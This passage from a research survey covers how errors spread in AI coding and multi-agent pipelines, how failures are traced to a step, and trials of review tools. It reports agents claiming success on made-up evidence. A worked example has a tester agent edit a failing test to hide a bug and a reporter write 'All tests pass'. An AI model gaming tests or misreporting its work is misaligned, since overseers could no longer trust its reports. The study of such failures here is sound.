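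For each failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| No recovery after this point | About 12 |
| First visible sign | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, so the chance to recover was usually shorter than it looks in the table. A minority of runs had much longer gaps, including 239 that stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "No recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover, so a person who stepped in might still have saved the run.

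In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version control system reported that this folder wasn't a repository. The pages themselves might have been fine, so reading them would not have exposed the mistake.

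The most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings. Lack of knowledge caused 24.0% of the errors, and ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused 14.9%. So in many failed runs the agent had the information it needed, as the first agent in the discount example did.

Zhao and colleagues also had a separate model judge from the beginnings of runs whether they had already passed the point of no recovery. It identified 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For runs that had gone wrong by ignoring a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%, since without the requirements the model had little chance of detecting that an agent was competently doing the wrong thing. Even with the requirements, it missed most of the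 lost runs.

In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of the run after the point of no recovery repairing the wrong problem. The agents often tried one plausible fix after another without questioning their diagnosis. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success based on made-up evidence, and 84% of those cases began at or after the point of no recovery. The closing report is therefore least reliable when a run has gone badly, as with the false claims of passing tests in *ExplainBench*.

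An agent's final summary can also be wrong because the agent misread an earlier result. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled the links between thoughts, actions and results in 120 trajectories. One label covers cases such as a failed test followed by the thought that the bug is fixed. If the summary repeats that thought, it contradicts the trajectory, but someone who reads only the summary won't notice.

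These runs used single agents, so they don't show how often an error passes from one pipeline step to the next. A single agent usually still has the original task to refer to, but later steps in a pipeline can lack even that. Pipeline errors may therefore stay hidden longer, though this study doesn't measure how much longer.

### What separate steps are good for

Splitting work into steps can also expose errors that a single call would hide. A single call produces only a final answer, which may not show that the model misread the request. With separate steps, the owner could read the one-sentence requirement and object to "100 or more" before any code existed. That check takes seconds, while finding the same mistake in a finished change could take an hour.

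Separate steps also make independent tests possible. Konstantinou and colleagues got their higher detection rate by using a new conversation without the faulty code, which is easy to arrange in a pipeline. The separation only helps if the tester receives the owner's message rather than the restated requirement. In a pilot study of ten real Java bugs, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) found that models could write expected results from a requirement without seeing any code, and that these followed the requirement more closely than the program.

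Agents also recover from many of their own mistakes when they notice them. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later overcame. Successful and failed runs showed visible signs of error about equally often, but agents responded in time to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. A separate checking step could make these signs harder to overlook, provided that the handoff includes them.

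Whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several ways of organising a group, using the same tools and computing budget. Groups did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that splits into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning in which each move depends on the one before. Errors spread less when a central agent checked the others' work. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks.

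Records of earlier steps also help, at least by reducing the effort of continuing the work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had new agents take over the same files. Some received only the files, while others also received the full record, a written summary, or notes with fixed fields such as test evidence and uncertainty.

With any kind of record, the new agents needed 20% to 59% fewer actions and messages. The full record also raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Summaries and notes raised it less, and the gains were clear for only one of the three models. But the full record made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

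In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), Li, Maeda and colleagues found that a structured handoff helped all six models tested recover relevant evidence from a repository. Neither experiment tested whether a record prevents a misreading. A note with a field for uncertainty could have carried the first agent's "probably" to the plan, but only if the agent had filled it in. Passing on the owner's message as well could help even if the field were blank, because a tester who reads "over 100" could check that an order of exactly 100 euros costs 100 euros.

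## Studies that trace a failed run back to the step that caused it

When a pipeline's result is wrong, a developer has to find the step to repair. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* that reading the record of one failed run often takes several minutes to tens of minutes. Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failed run. Research on automating it grew quickly after Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published a set of failed runs for testing.

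### What makes an error decisive

Let $\tau$ be the trajectory of a run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent at step $i$ had acted correctly and the later steps had continued from there. The error at step $i$ of a failed run is decisive if $Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0$. Several errors can meet this condition, so researchers take the earliest:

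$$i^{*} = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}.$$

The answer to look for is the step $i^{*}$ together with the agent that acted at that step.

Here is a made-up log for the shop's discount rule. The run failed because an order of exactly 100 euros got the discount, which the owner wanted only for orders over 100.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
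| 1 | Analyst | Writes the requirement "orders of 100 euros or more" | Yes |
| 2 | Coder | Tries to open a file that doesn't exist and gets an error message | No |
| 3 | Coder | Finds the right file and writes `total >= 100` | Yes |
| 4 | Tester | Runs the old tests, and the one expecting full price at 100 euros fails | No, this was the right thing to do |
| 5 | Tester | Changes that test's order to 90 euros | Yes, if the tester had corrected the code instead |
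| 6 | Reporter | Writes "All tests pass" | No, the code would still be wrong |

The only error message appears at step 2, and it doesn't affect the result because the coder finds the right file immediately afterwards. The first sign of the real problem is the failing test at step 4, three steps after the analyst's mistake.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 all contain decisive errors, because correcting any one of them would have saved the run. The coder's error counts under this definition even though the coder may have had no way of knowing that the requirement was wrong. Researchers can take the earliest error to get a single answer to score against, but it isn't always the most useful one to fix. If a team only improves the analyst's instructions, the tester will still edit failing tests and may hide the next mistake too.

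### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, and they average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 51.6 steps. The tasks come from two public collections of general assistant work, GAIA and AssistantBench. One AssistantBench task is to find which gyms in West Virginia are within five miles of the Mothman Museum.

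For Who&When, experts read the logs and discussed them over several rounds until they agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. They did not rerun anything to check their judgments of what a correction would have done. A high score therefore means agreement with these experts, who could be wrong about how a corrected run would have ended.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, judge the steps one at a time, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists these scores for the three methods when the model isn't given the correct answer to the task.

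| | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 59.5% | 48.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 34.3% | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log clearly helped identify the agent responsible for the failure. In short logs, all three methods were slightly worse than chance at identifying the step that caused it.

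### Scores in late 2026

Results are much better now. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026) asked recent models directly which step caused a failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) had a model trace how errors spread through a run. Luo, Ling and Fang (*CoLFA*, 2026) used fixed rules to select related steps for a model to read.

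| Method and model | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
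| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.3% | 62.1% | 54.8% | 29.3% |

Current methods find the right step in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones. These results aren't suitable for ranking the methods, though, because the test conditions differed. Zheng and colleagues' long logs average only 29 steps, and their percentages correspond to 28 logs instead of 58. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, but Liao and colleagues did not. Having the answers can improve accuracy considerably. When Wang and colleagues withheld them from their own method, its accuracy on short logs fell from 52.0% to 45.6% for identifying the step and from 76.8% to 68.8% for identifying the agent.

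The benchmark is also too small to separate methods with similar scores. Liao and colleagues report scoring 3.45 percentage points higher than Wang and colleagues at finding the step that caused the failure in long logs, a difference of two logs out of 58. With so few logs, a score of 32.8% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods, including Wang and colleagues', under the same conditions. On long logs, the step accuracy of Wang and colleagues' method was 13.8% with one model and 10.3% with another, compared with 29.3% in the original paper. A team that adopts a method therefore can't count on getting its published accuracy. The models were different from those in the original paper, so the lower scores don't show that the original figure was wrong.

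Tracing the cause of a failure is even harder in longer runs. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, without giving the model the correct answers. The method found the exact step that caused the failure in at most 23.6% of the runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. It named the right agent in about half.

### Asking a model to read the log

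Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models, but the prompt matters too. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each log whole, in a single pass. On the long logs, it found the right step 3.4% of the time with the original prompt and 29.3% of the time with a prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models contain more information about the error than their answers reveal. They trained simple classifiers to pick out the decisive step from the internal activations of seven small models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself found it in 14.3% with the best prompt. The classifier was trained on logs with known answers, so it may have partly learned what decisive steps in this benchmark tend to look like. Zheng and colleagues then strengthened the connection between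 the parts of the model that attend to the likely step and the parts that write the answer. This raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%, which suggests that the model contained at least some usable information about the error.

### Building a graph of which step depends on which

A log lists steps in order of time, but an error spreads from a step to whichever later steps use its output. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the log into a graph before looking for the error:

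1. A model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
2. It links steps that use each other's output.
3. For each subtask, it writes down what a good result would have looked like.
4. It works backwards from the end, comparing each subtask with that description, then narrows the search to agents and finally to steps.
5. It rules out steps that only passed on an earlier error, and errors that an agent later corrected.

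In one example, a coordinating agent noted at step 14 that a place had to be within a five-minute walk. A web-browsing agent overlooked this requirement at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. The graph helps separate the browsing agent's mistake from its later consequences.

The graph isn't enough by itself. On long logs, adding only the graph raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang and colleagues also warn that a made-up link in the graph can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

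Luo and colleagues avoid that problem by building the links with fixed rules. Their program connects steps where one agent hands work to another, or where the same distinctive number, name or quotation reappears. A model then reads the connected steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest, and picks the decisive step. This takes about 7,000 tokens per log, roughly a tenth of what Wang and colleagues' method used in the same comparison. However, the model can't pick a step that the rules left out.

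### Modelling how the error spread

Liao and colleagues' method focuses on what happened to an error after it entered the run. Its five stages would work on the discount log roughly as follows.

1. **Find where the failure shows.** A model uses only the task description to state what success requires, here that an order of exactly 100 euros costs 100 euros. It then looks through the last five steps for the run's final answer, which is the closing report at step 6.
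2. **Structure the log.** The model groups steps into subtasks and records which information each step took from an earlier one.
3. **Trace the error.** Starting from the final answer, the program collects every earlier step that contributed to it. The missing file at step 2 contributed nothing, so it drops out. The model then goes forward through the remaining steps and notes where an error entered, passed on, changed or disappeared. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress.
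4. **Choose candidates.** The model picks up to two steps from the traced error and up to two from the loops. For the discount log, these might be the analyst's rewording at step 1 and the edited test at step 5.
5. **Test each candidate.** The model judges whether a small repair at that step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, fixed rules favour the step that introduced the error over the steps that carried it out, which points to the analyst.

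Removing error tracing reduced the method's step accuracy on long logs from 32.8% to 1.7%. Removing the search for loops barely changed accuracy on long logs but reduced it from 50.0% to 33.3% on short ones.

The claim that this method beats Wang and colleagues' is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of results come from different models. Liao and colleagues got their best scores with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their method found the right step in 40.5% of short logs and 24.6% of long ones. Wang and colleagues had reported higher scores, 45.6% and 29.3%, with an earlier DeepSeek model. Neither method was given the correct answers in these tests. The lead may therefore depend on how well the prompts suit a particular model.

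The fifth stage is also a judgement, since nobody reruns anything. Liao and colleagues justify this by saying that the benchmark's experts worked the same way. That is reasonable for matching the experts' labels, but it doesn't test whether the repair works.

### Correcting the step and running again

The direct test of whether a step caused the failure is to correct that step, keep everything before it, and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) includes this rerun in its definition of a decisive error, and *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging tool that tests suspected steps this way. The tool needs checkpoints to restart from, and adding them to existing systems took considerable engineering work.

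A single successful rerun doesn't prove much, because the same agents may do better the second time by chance. Suppose that a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if someone restarted it without correcting anything. If a developer "corrects" ten harmless steps and reruns each once, the chance that at least one of them looks decisive is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

A fair test therefore has to rerun the step several times with the correction and several times without it, then compare the success rates.

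Wang and colleagues' comparison includes FAMAS, a method that replays each task many times and looks for statistical patterns in the resulting runs. FAMAS found the right step in 41.4% of long logs, more than any other method in the table of recent results that was tested on all 58, though it had access to the correct answers. It used about 432,000 tokens per long log, nearly eight times as many as Wang and colleagues' method, and found the right step in only 23.8% of short logs.

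### Runs with more than one error

A diagnosis of the discount log that named only the earliest decisive error would omit the tester's edit. Two collections record several errors per run. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people label the type and position of each error in 148 long records. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

The other collection, MAST, is larger but less precise. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that it covers more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts their problems into 14 types. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The list in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes "Fail to Ask for Clarification", which fits the analyst who guessed what "over 100" meant, and "Incorrect Verification", which fits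 the tester.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, use the fact that some errors tend to lead to others. They draw a link from error type $A$ to type $B$ if $A$ usually comes first when both occur, and if $B$ is more common in runs that contain $A$:

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A) > 0.$$

In practice, both measures must exceed a set threshold. To test whether error $A$ caused error $B$, one model repaired $A$ in a recorded run and continued the agent's reasoning, with all tool results held fixed. Another model then judged whether $B$ had gone away. In TRAIL, for example, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context.

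To diagnose a new run, a model first lists the errors it sees, then looks again for errors that often follow from those. On TRAIL's coding tasks, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for recognising which types of error a run contained from 26.7% to 39.0%. F1 combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were reported. But the model still rarely found both the type and the position of an error on those tasks, improving only from 1.4% to 2.0%.

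Hou and colleagues built the links from all the labelled runs, including the ones used for scoring. When they held some runs out, the F1 score still improved for both models they tried, though the TRAIL part of this check had only 25 runs.

Hou and colleagues describe collections with several labelled errors per run as scarce. TRAIL's 148 records show where the errors occur, but MAST's labels don't, so Hou and colleagues had a model add the positions to the 393 runs they used. People haven't fully checked the result. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) adds 263 failures of coding agents. Each has a main label for the earliest mistake that explains the outcome, and some have further labels for problems such as carrying a known failure forward. Because such labelling takes expert time, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes learning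 from failed runs that have no labels for individual steps.

### Explaining the failure to a developer

A developer needs more than a step number to know what to repair. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that turns a coding agent's record into a report with a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause and suggested repairs. GPT-4 first sorts the failure into one of five categories, and the written explanation builds on that category.

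Joshi tested the reports on 10 developers and 10 people in non-technical jobs such as product management. Each person saw three failures: one as a raw record, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with the structured report.

| | Raw record | Chatbot's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying the cause, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Score for identifying the cause, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
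| Minutes to understand, developers | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Confidence out of 7, developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

These differences are large, and a good report plausibly saves time. The failures behind the system were simple, though. They came from 32 failed runs on short programming exercises, and 18 of those ran out of attempts under limits that Joshi had set, some as low as one. The paper is also inconsistent about the causes. One table lists a single planning failure among the 32, but the discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%.

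The study also describes no condition in which readers saw a report that gave the wrong cause, although GPT-4 put 6 of the 32 failures in the wrong category. A reader who repeats the report's diagnosis can score well only when it is right. If wrong reports raise confidence as much as right ones, nearly one report in five could leave a developer sure of the wrong cause.

### When the diagnosis is itself a plausible explanation

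A model-written account of a failure can be as misleading as any other explanation a tool writes. Luo and colleagues' method with Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right step in 46.2% of all the Who&When logs, so a developer who always repaired the named step would repair the wrong one more than half the time. The account could sound convincing even when it named the wrong step. For the discount log, the explanation "The run failed because the tester changed a test" is true, but a developer who believed it might never look at the requirement.

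Models can also excuse an agent's mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether a coding agent failed through its own mistake or because of a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or an unreliable test. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent. In the discount log, a model might write that the old test was out of date, and a developer who accepted this would approve the edit that hid the mistake.

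The best model in that study could run code and tests while investigating, and its agreement with human judgements had a kappa of 0.83, compared with just over 0.84 between human annotators on 158 cases. So a capable model with access to the evidence can do well at this narrower question, although running code didn't help every model. The quality of longer reports also depends on the model that writes them, as *TraceSIR* (2026) acknowledges about its own system. Hou and colleagues advise people to review such output and not treat it as a definitive diagnosis.

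A diagnosis that names a step at least gives the reviewer something specific to check. For the discount log, a developer could compare the analyst's requirement with the owner's message in under a minute, and the mismatch would show that the tester's edit wasn't the earliest decisive error. Confirming that a named step was the earliest takes longer, because the developer has to check every step before it.

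### From general tasks to software

Most of these results come from web searches and questions with one correct answer, but Jiang and colleagues report separate scores for coding runs. Reading the whole log at once identified the right agent in 66.1% of these runs. It identified the right step in only 7.9%, compared with 22.2% on general agent tasks. Their own method, trained on labelled runs, reached 85.0% for the agent and 52.8% for the step. In coding runs too, the agent was much easier to identify than the step. Training on similar runs helps, but a company would need labelled failures from its own pipeline to get the same benefit.

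Coding tasks also provide evidence that web searches don't. A developer can restore the files as they were at step 3, change one line and run the tests. *TrajAudit*, a method for coding agents described in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, starts its search from the output of failing tests. Good error labels also exist for coding agents. For example, Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs and marked the decisive errors in those that failed, though these were runs of single agents.

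All of these methods start from a run that someone already knows has failed. The benchmarks identify the failed runs, but in the discount pipeline every test passed and the closing report described the run as successful, so nobody would have had a reason to look for an error. If someone finds the mistake through a customer's invoice a year later, the team can trace it only if someone kept the log or another provenance record.

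## Trials of ways to make developers check and errors traceable

Finding a wrong discount rule through a complaint about an invoice is slow and expensive. Researchers have tried several ways to catch such errors before anyone merges the code, and a few ways to keep better records in case one gets through. Most of these methods take developers' time or use computing power, so a useful trial has to measure that as well as the errors caught.

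### Showing the choices a model made

As a model writes code, it gives every possible next token a probability, but users normally see only the tokens it picked. In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built HiLDe, a code completion tool that also shows some of the tokens the model didn't pick. For each likely alternative, the tool generates the rest of the line and has a smaller model assess how the result would differ and how much that matters. It then highlights the few places where another choice would change the program's behaviour.

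In the shop's code, HiLDe might highlight the `>` in `total > 50` and offer `>=`, with a note that orders of exactly 50 euros would then ship free. If the developer picks the alternative, the model rewrites the code that follows. The alternatives give the developer a specific reason to doubt the original code, like the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

Highlighting all code that the model generated with low confidence would often flag variable names and miss popular functions that are insecure, although it would be simpler. Stated probabilities also did little to help people in the law-test experiment.

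In the trial, 18 people, 16 of them students, each did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that ran on the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers chose tasks, such as storing a password, on which the model tends to write insecure code. They asked for code that participants would be comfortable putting in a public repository, but didn't mention security.

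| | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Vulnerabilities that participants deliberately repaired | 30 | 12 |
| Average seconds before accepting a suggestion | 76 | 36 |
| Average seconds per task | 515 | 396 |
| Confidence in the solution, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Participants' code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, a significant difference, but each task took them about two minutes longer. They were equally confident with both tools, though their code still had more than two vulnerabilities on average with HiLDe. The paper also says that participants trusted AI code more with HiLDe, but the averages it gives are 3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 without it, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

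Much of the improvement may have come from HiLDe offering better options rather than from participants checking more carefully. The ordinary assistant suggested only a weak way of protecting passwords, and every solution written with it protected them weakly. HiLDe listed stronger methods, so participants could choose one without knowing much about security.

A list of options can also limit what people consider. One task required code to check that a file was inside a safe folder. HiLDe users often picked an alternative that was safer than the default but still let an attacker get around the check with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. None of them found the complete fix, but one participant using the ordinary assistant did, after looking up the documentation. Similarly, a developer choosing between `>` and `>=` would still need to read the shipping policy.

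The tool needs the model's token probabilities, so the researchers ran an open model on their own two graphics processors. A few participants found the highlighting overwhelming, and choosing an alternative sometimes made the model overwrite their earlier edits.

### Putting explanations into a fixed format

Static analysis tools look for flaws without running the program, and their messages are often terse. For example, a CodeQL warning about one function reads "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd" without explaining the danger or suggesting a repair. In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite CodeQL's findings in a fixed format. Each report had to give the flaw's type, severity and location, describe the problem and how an attacker could exploit it, and suggest a fix with a reason. A separate program checked that every required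 item was present.

The 25 participants, most of them students, each repaired three C programs of about 100 lines. They had a report in the new format for one program, CodeQL's own report for another, and a report from Amazon Q, an AI assistant, for the third.

Mamede and colleagues report that developers took 67% as long to repair flaws with the new format as with CodeQL's reports. They base this figure on a statistical model of the correct repairs. For one of the three programs, the model estimates 211 seconds with the new format and 316 with CodeQL. For another, it estimates a repair time of minus 105 seconds, so the 67% is rough at best. Participants understood the flaws about equally well with either report.

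The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the new reports suggested a specific fix for each program and CodeQL suggested none. Having a fix to adapt would probably save time in any format. The trial had no group that received the same facts and fix in ordinary paragraphs, which researchers would need to test whether a constrained explanation helps where a free one doesn't.

A format check also doesn't verify that a statement is true. Suppose the shop required every pull request to describe the behaviour at any limit. The agent could write "Orders of 50 euros ship free, smaller orders pay" beside `total > 49`, and the pull request would pass the check. Requiring the description could still help prevent omissions, which did the most harm in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, and it would give the reviewer a specific claim to test.

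The results with Amazon Q suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. Amazon Q missed the flaw in two programs and suggested wrong fixes for all three. Nobody who had its report made a correct repair, even for the program where it had found the flaw, while some people with CodeQL's reports did. Only about eight people saw each combination of report and program, so this evidence is tentative.

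### Hiding AI patches from reviewers

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed patch. For example, if a reviewer asks for a check that a value exists, the tool writes the check, and the developer who submitted the change can accept it. Meta ran two randomized trials in late 2024 to see whether the tool slowed reviews down. In the October trial, reviewers saw the patches. In the November trial, developers still saw the patches on their own changes, but reviewers had to click to expand them.

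| Difference from reviews without AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time from publishing the change to closing it | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

Engineers said they felt obliged to vet any AI patch before approving the change. Meta treated the resulting delay as harmful and kept the patches collapsed.

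Some of the extra time was probably wasted, because authors applied only about a fifth of the patches that the tool displayed, and reviewers were mostly checking code that nobody used. Their checks also don't seem to have stopped many patches. Authors applied a patch for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change when reviewers could see the patches, and for 10.5% when the patches were collapsed. If reviewers had been stopping many bad patches, that share should have been higher when the patches were collapsed. But authors may have accepted different patches in the two conditions, even though the shares were similar.

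Even a little useful checking could justify the delay. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes of attention and an escaped bug wastes ten hours. A 6.7% delay adds 80 seconds per review, which is recovered if the extra time prevents one bug in about 450 reviews. Meta's trials can't show whether it did, because they measured time and not defects. The tool normally displayed a patch only after it had passed automated checks, so any remaining bugs would be ones that a person has to find.

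Collapsing the patches leaves that job mainly to the author, who may want to finish and move on. A trial that also counted later bug reports and reverted changes in each group could show whether reviewers' attention was worthwhile.

### Explanations that run

*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) replaced prose explanations of bugs with three conditions that a computer can check. For the shop's original free-shipping bug, the conditions might be as follows.

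| Condition | What it describes | In the shop's code |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which inputs trigger the bug | The total is exactly 50 euros |
| Infection | What goes wrong inside the program | `total > 50` is false for an order that should ship free |
| Output | What a user would notice | The shop charges for shipping |

AutoCodeSherpa combines the input and output conditions into a property-based test, like those in *ExplainBench*. It runs the test on the patched program and rejects the patch if the bug still appears. Kang and colleagues tried this on 396 patches that an agent called SpecRover had written for real bugs, and compared the results with those from tests written by SpecRover itself and by another agent, OpenHands.

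| Source of the test | Wrong patches rejected, of 245 | Correct patches rejected, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 (43%) | 19 (13%) |
| OpenHands | 47 (19%) | 15 (10%) |
| SpecRover | 29 (12%) | 4 (3%) |

AutoCodeSherpa caught more than twice as many wrong patches as either alternative, but more than half of the patches it accepted were wrong. Of the 124 patches it rejected, 105 were wrong. That proportion would be lower with a better coding agent. If 80 patches in 100 were correct and AutoCodeSherpa rejected correct and wrong patches at the same rates as before, it would reject about 10 correct patches and 9 wrong ones. Wrong patches would make up 14% of those it accepted, compared with 20% of all patches.

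Many of the misses came from what the bug reports left out. In 51 of the 140 missed cases, the report didn't fully say what the program should do instead, and in 36 the developers' own fix went beyond the report. In the other 53, the test only checked whether the program still raised an error. The shop's faulty patch, `total > 49`, would be missed in a similar way. The customer complained only about an order of exactly 50 euros, and the patch gives that order free shipping. The test would therefore pass without trying an order of 49.50, which the patch wrongly gives free shipping too.

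A wrong executable explanation is easier to expose than wrong prose because a computer can test it before anyone reads it. AutoCodeSherpa runs each test on the unrepaired program, where every input it generates should trigger the bug. If some inputs don't, or cause an unrelated failure, the model must revise the test. With GPT-5-mini, 52% of the first versions were correct, compared with 73% of the final ones. The process corrected 83 wrong tests and discarded another 35, but it also broke 2 correct tests and discarded another 9.

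More than a quarter of the final tests were still wrong, because you can't tell from running a test whether it matches what users need. One explanation also gave the wrong location for the fault. Django has two functions called `urlize`, and the explanation focused on the one that only calls the other.

When another agent received the conditions in a written report, the share of its patches that passed the developers' test rose from 29.2% to 47.0%. AutoCodeSherpa cost roughly one dollar per bug, about twenty times as much as *ExplainBench*'s audit agent. No developers took part in Kang and colleagues' trial, so it can't show whether people would read such a test or trust it too much if it passed.

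### Adding a second model as reviewer

A team can also have another model review each change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude models on 90 patches for Django in November 2026. Of these, 35 counted as correct and 55 as wrong. Most of the wrong patches counted as wrong because they failed stricter tests after passing the usual ones. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the bug report and run code, but didn't see what the patch's author had written about it. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose tool has a second model review every change.

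| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
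| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Raising effort often helped more than using a stronger model. Haiku, the cheapest of the three, accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than Opus did at low effort, for less than a fifth of the price. For Opus, going from medium to high effort caught only one more wrong patch. Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus, so the comparisons between models need to be repeated.

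Using two models would help, but only to a limited extent, because they caught many of the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29, Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and both rejected 22. A team that rejected a patch whenever either model did would stop 34 wrong patches, four more than Opus alone at high effort, for about 10 cents per patch. It would also reject up to six correct patches instead of two. If the models' mistakes were independent, the pair would have stopped about 42 wrong patches. A model from another company might miss fewer of the same patches, but this study didn't include one.

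No setting caught much more than half of the wrong patches, although the labels may be too strict. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether the bug reports required what the failing tests checked. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the report may not require this. It found a clear requirement for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. Six patches are too few to estimate reliably how often these reviewers miss a genuine error.

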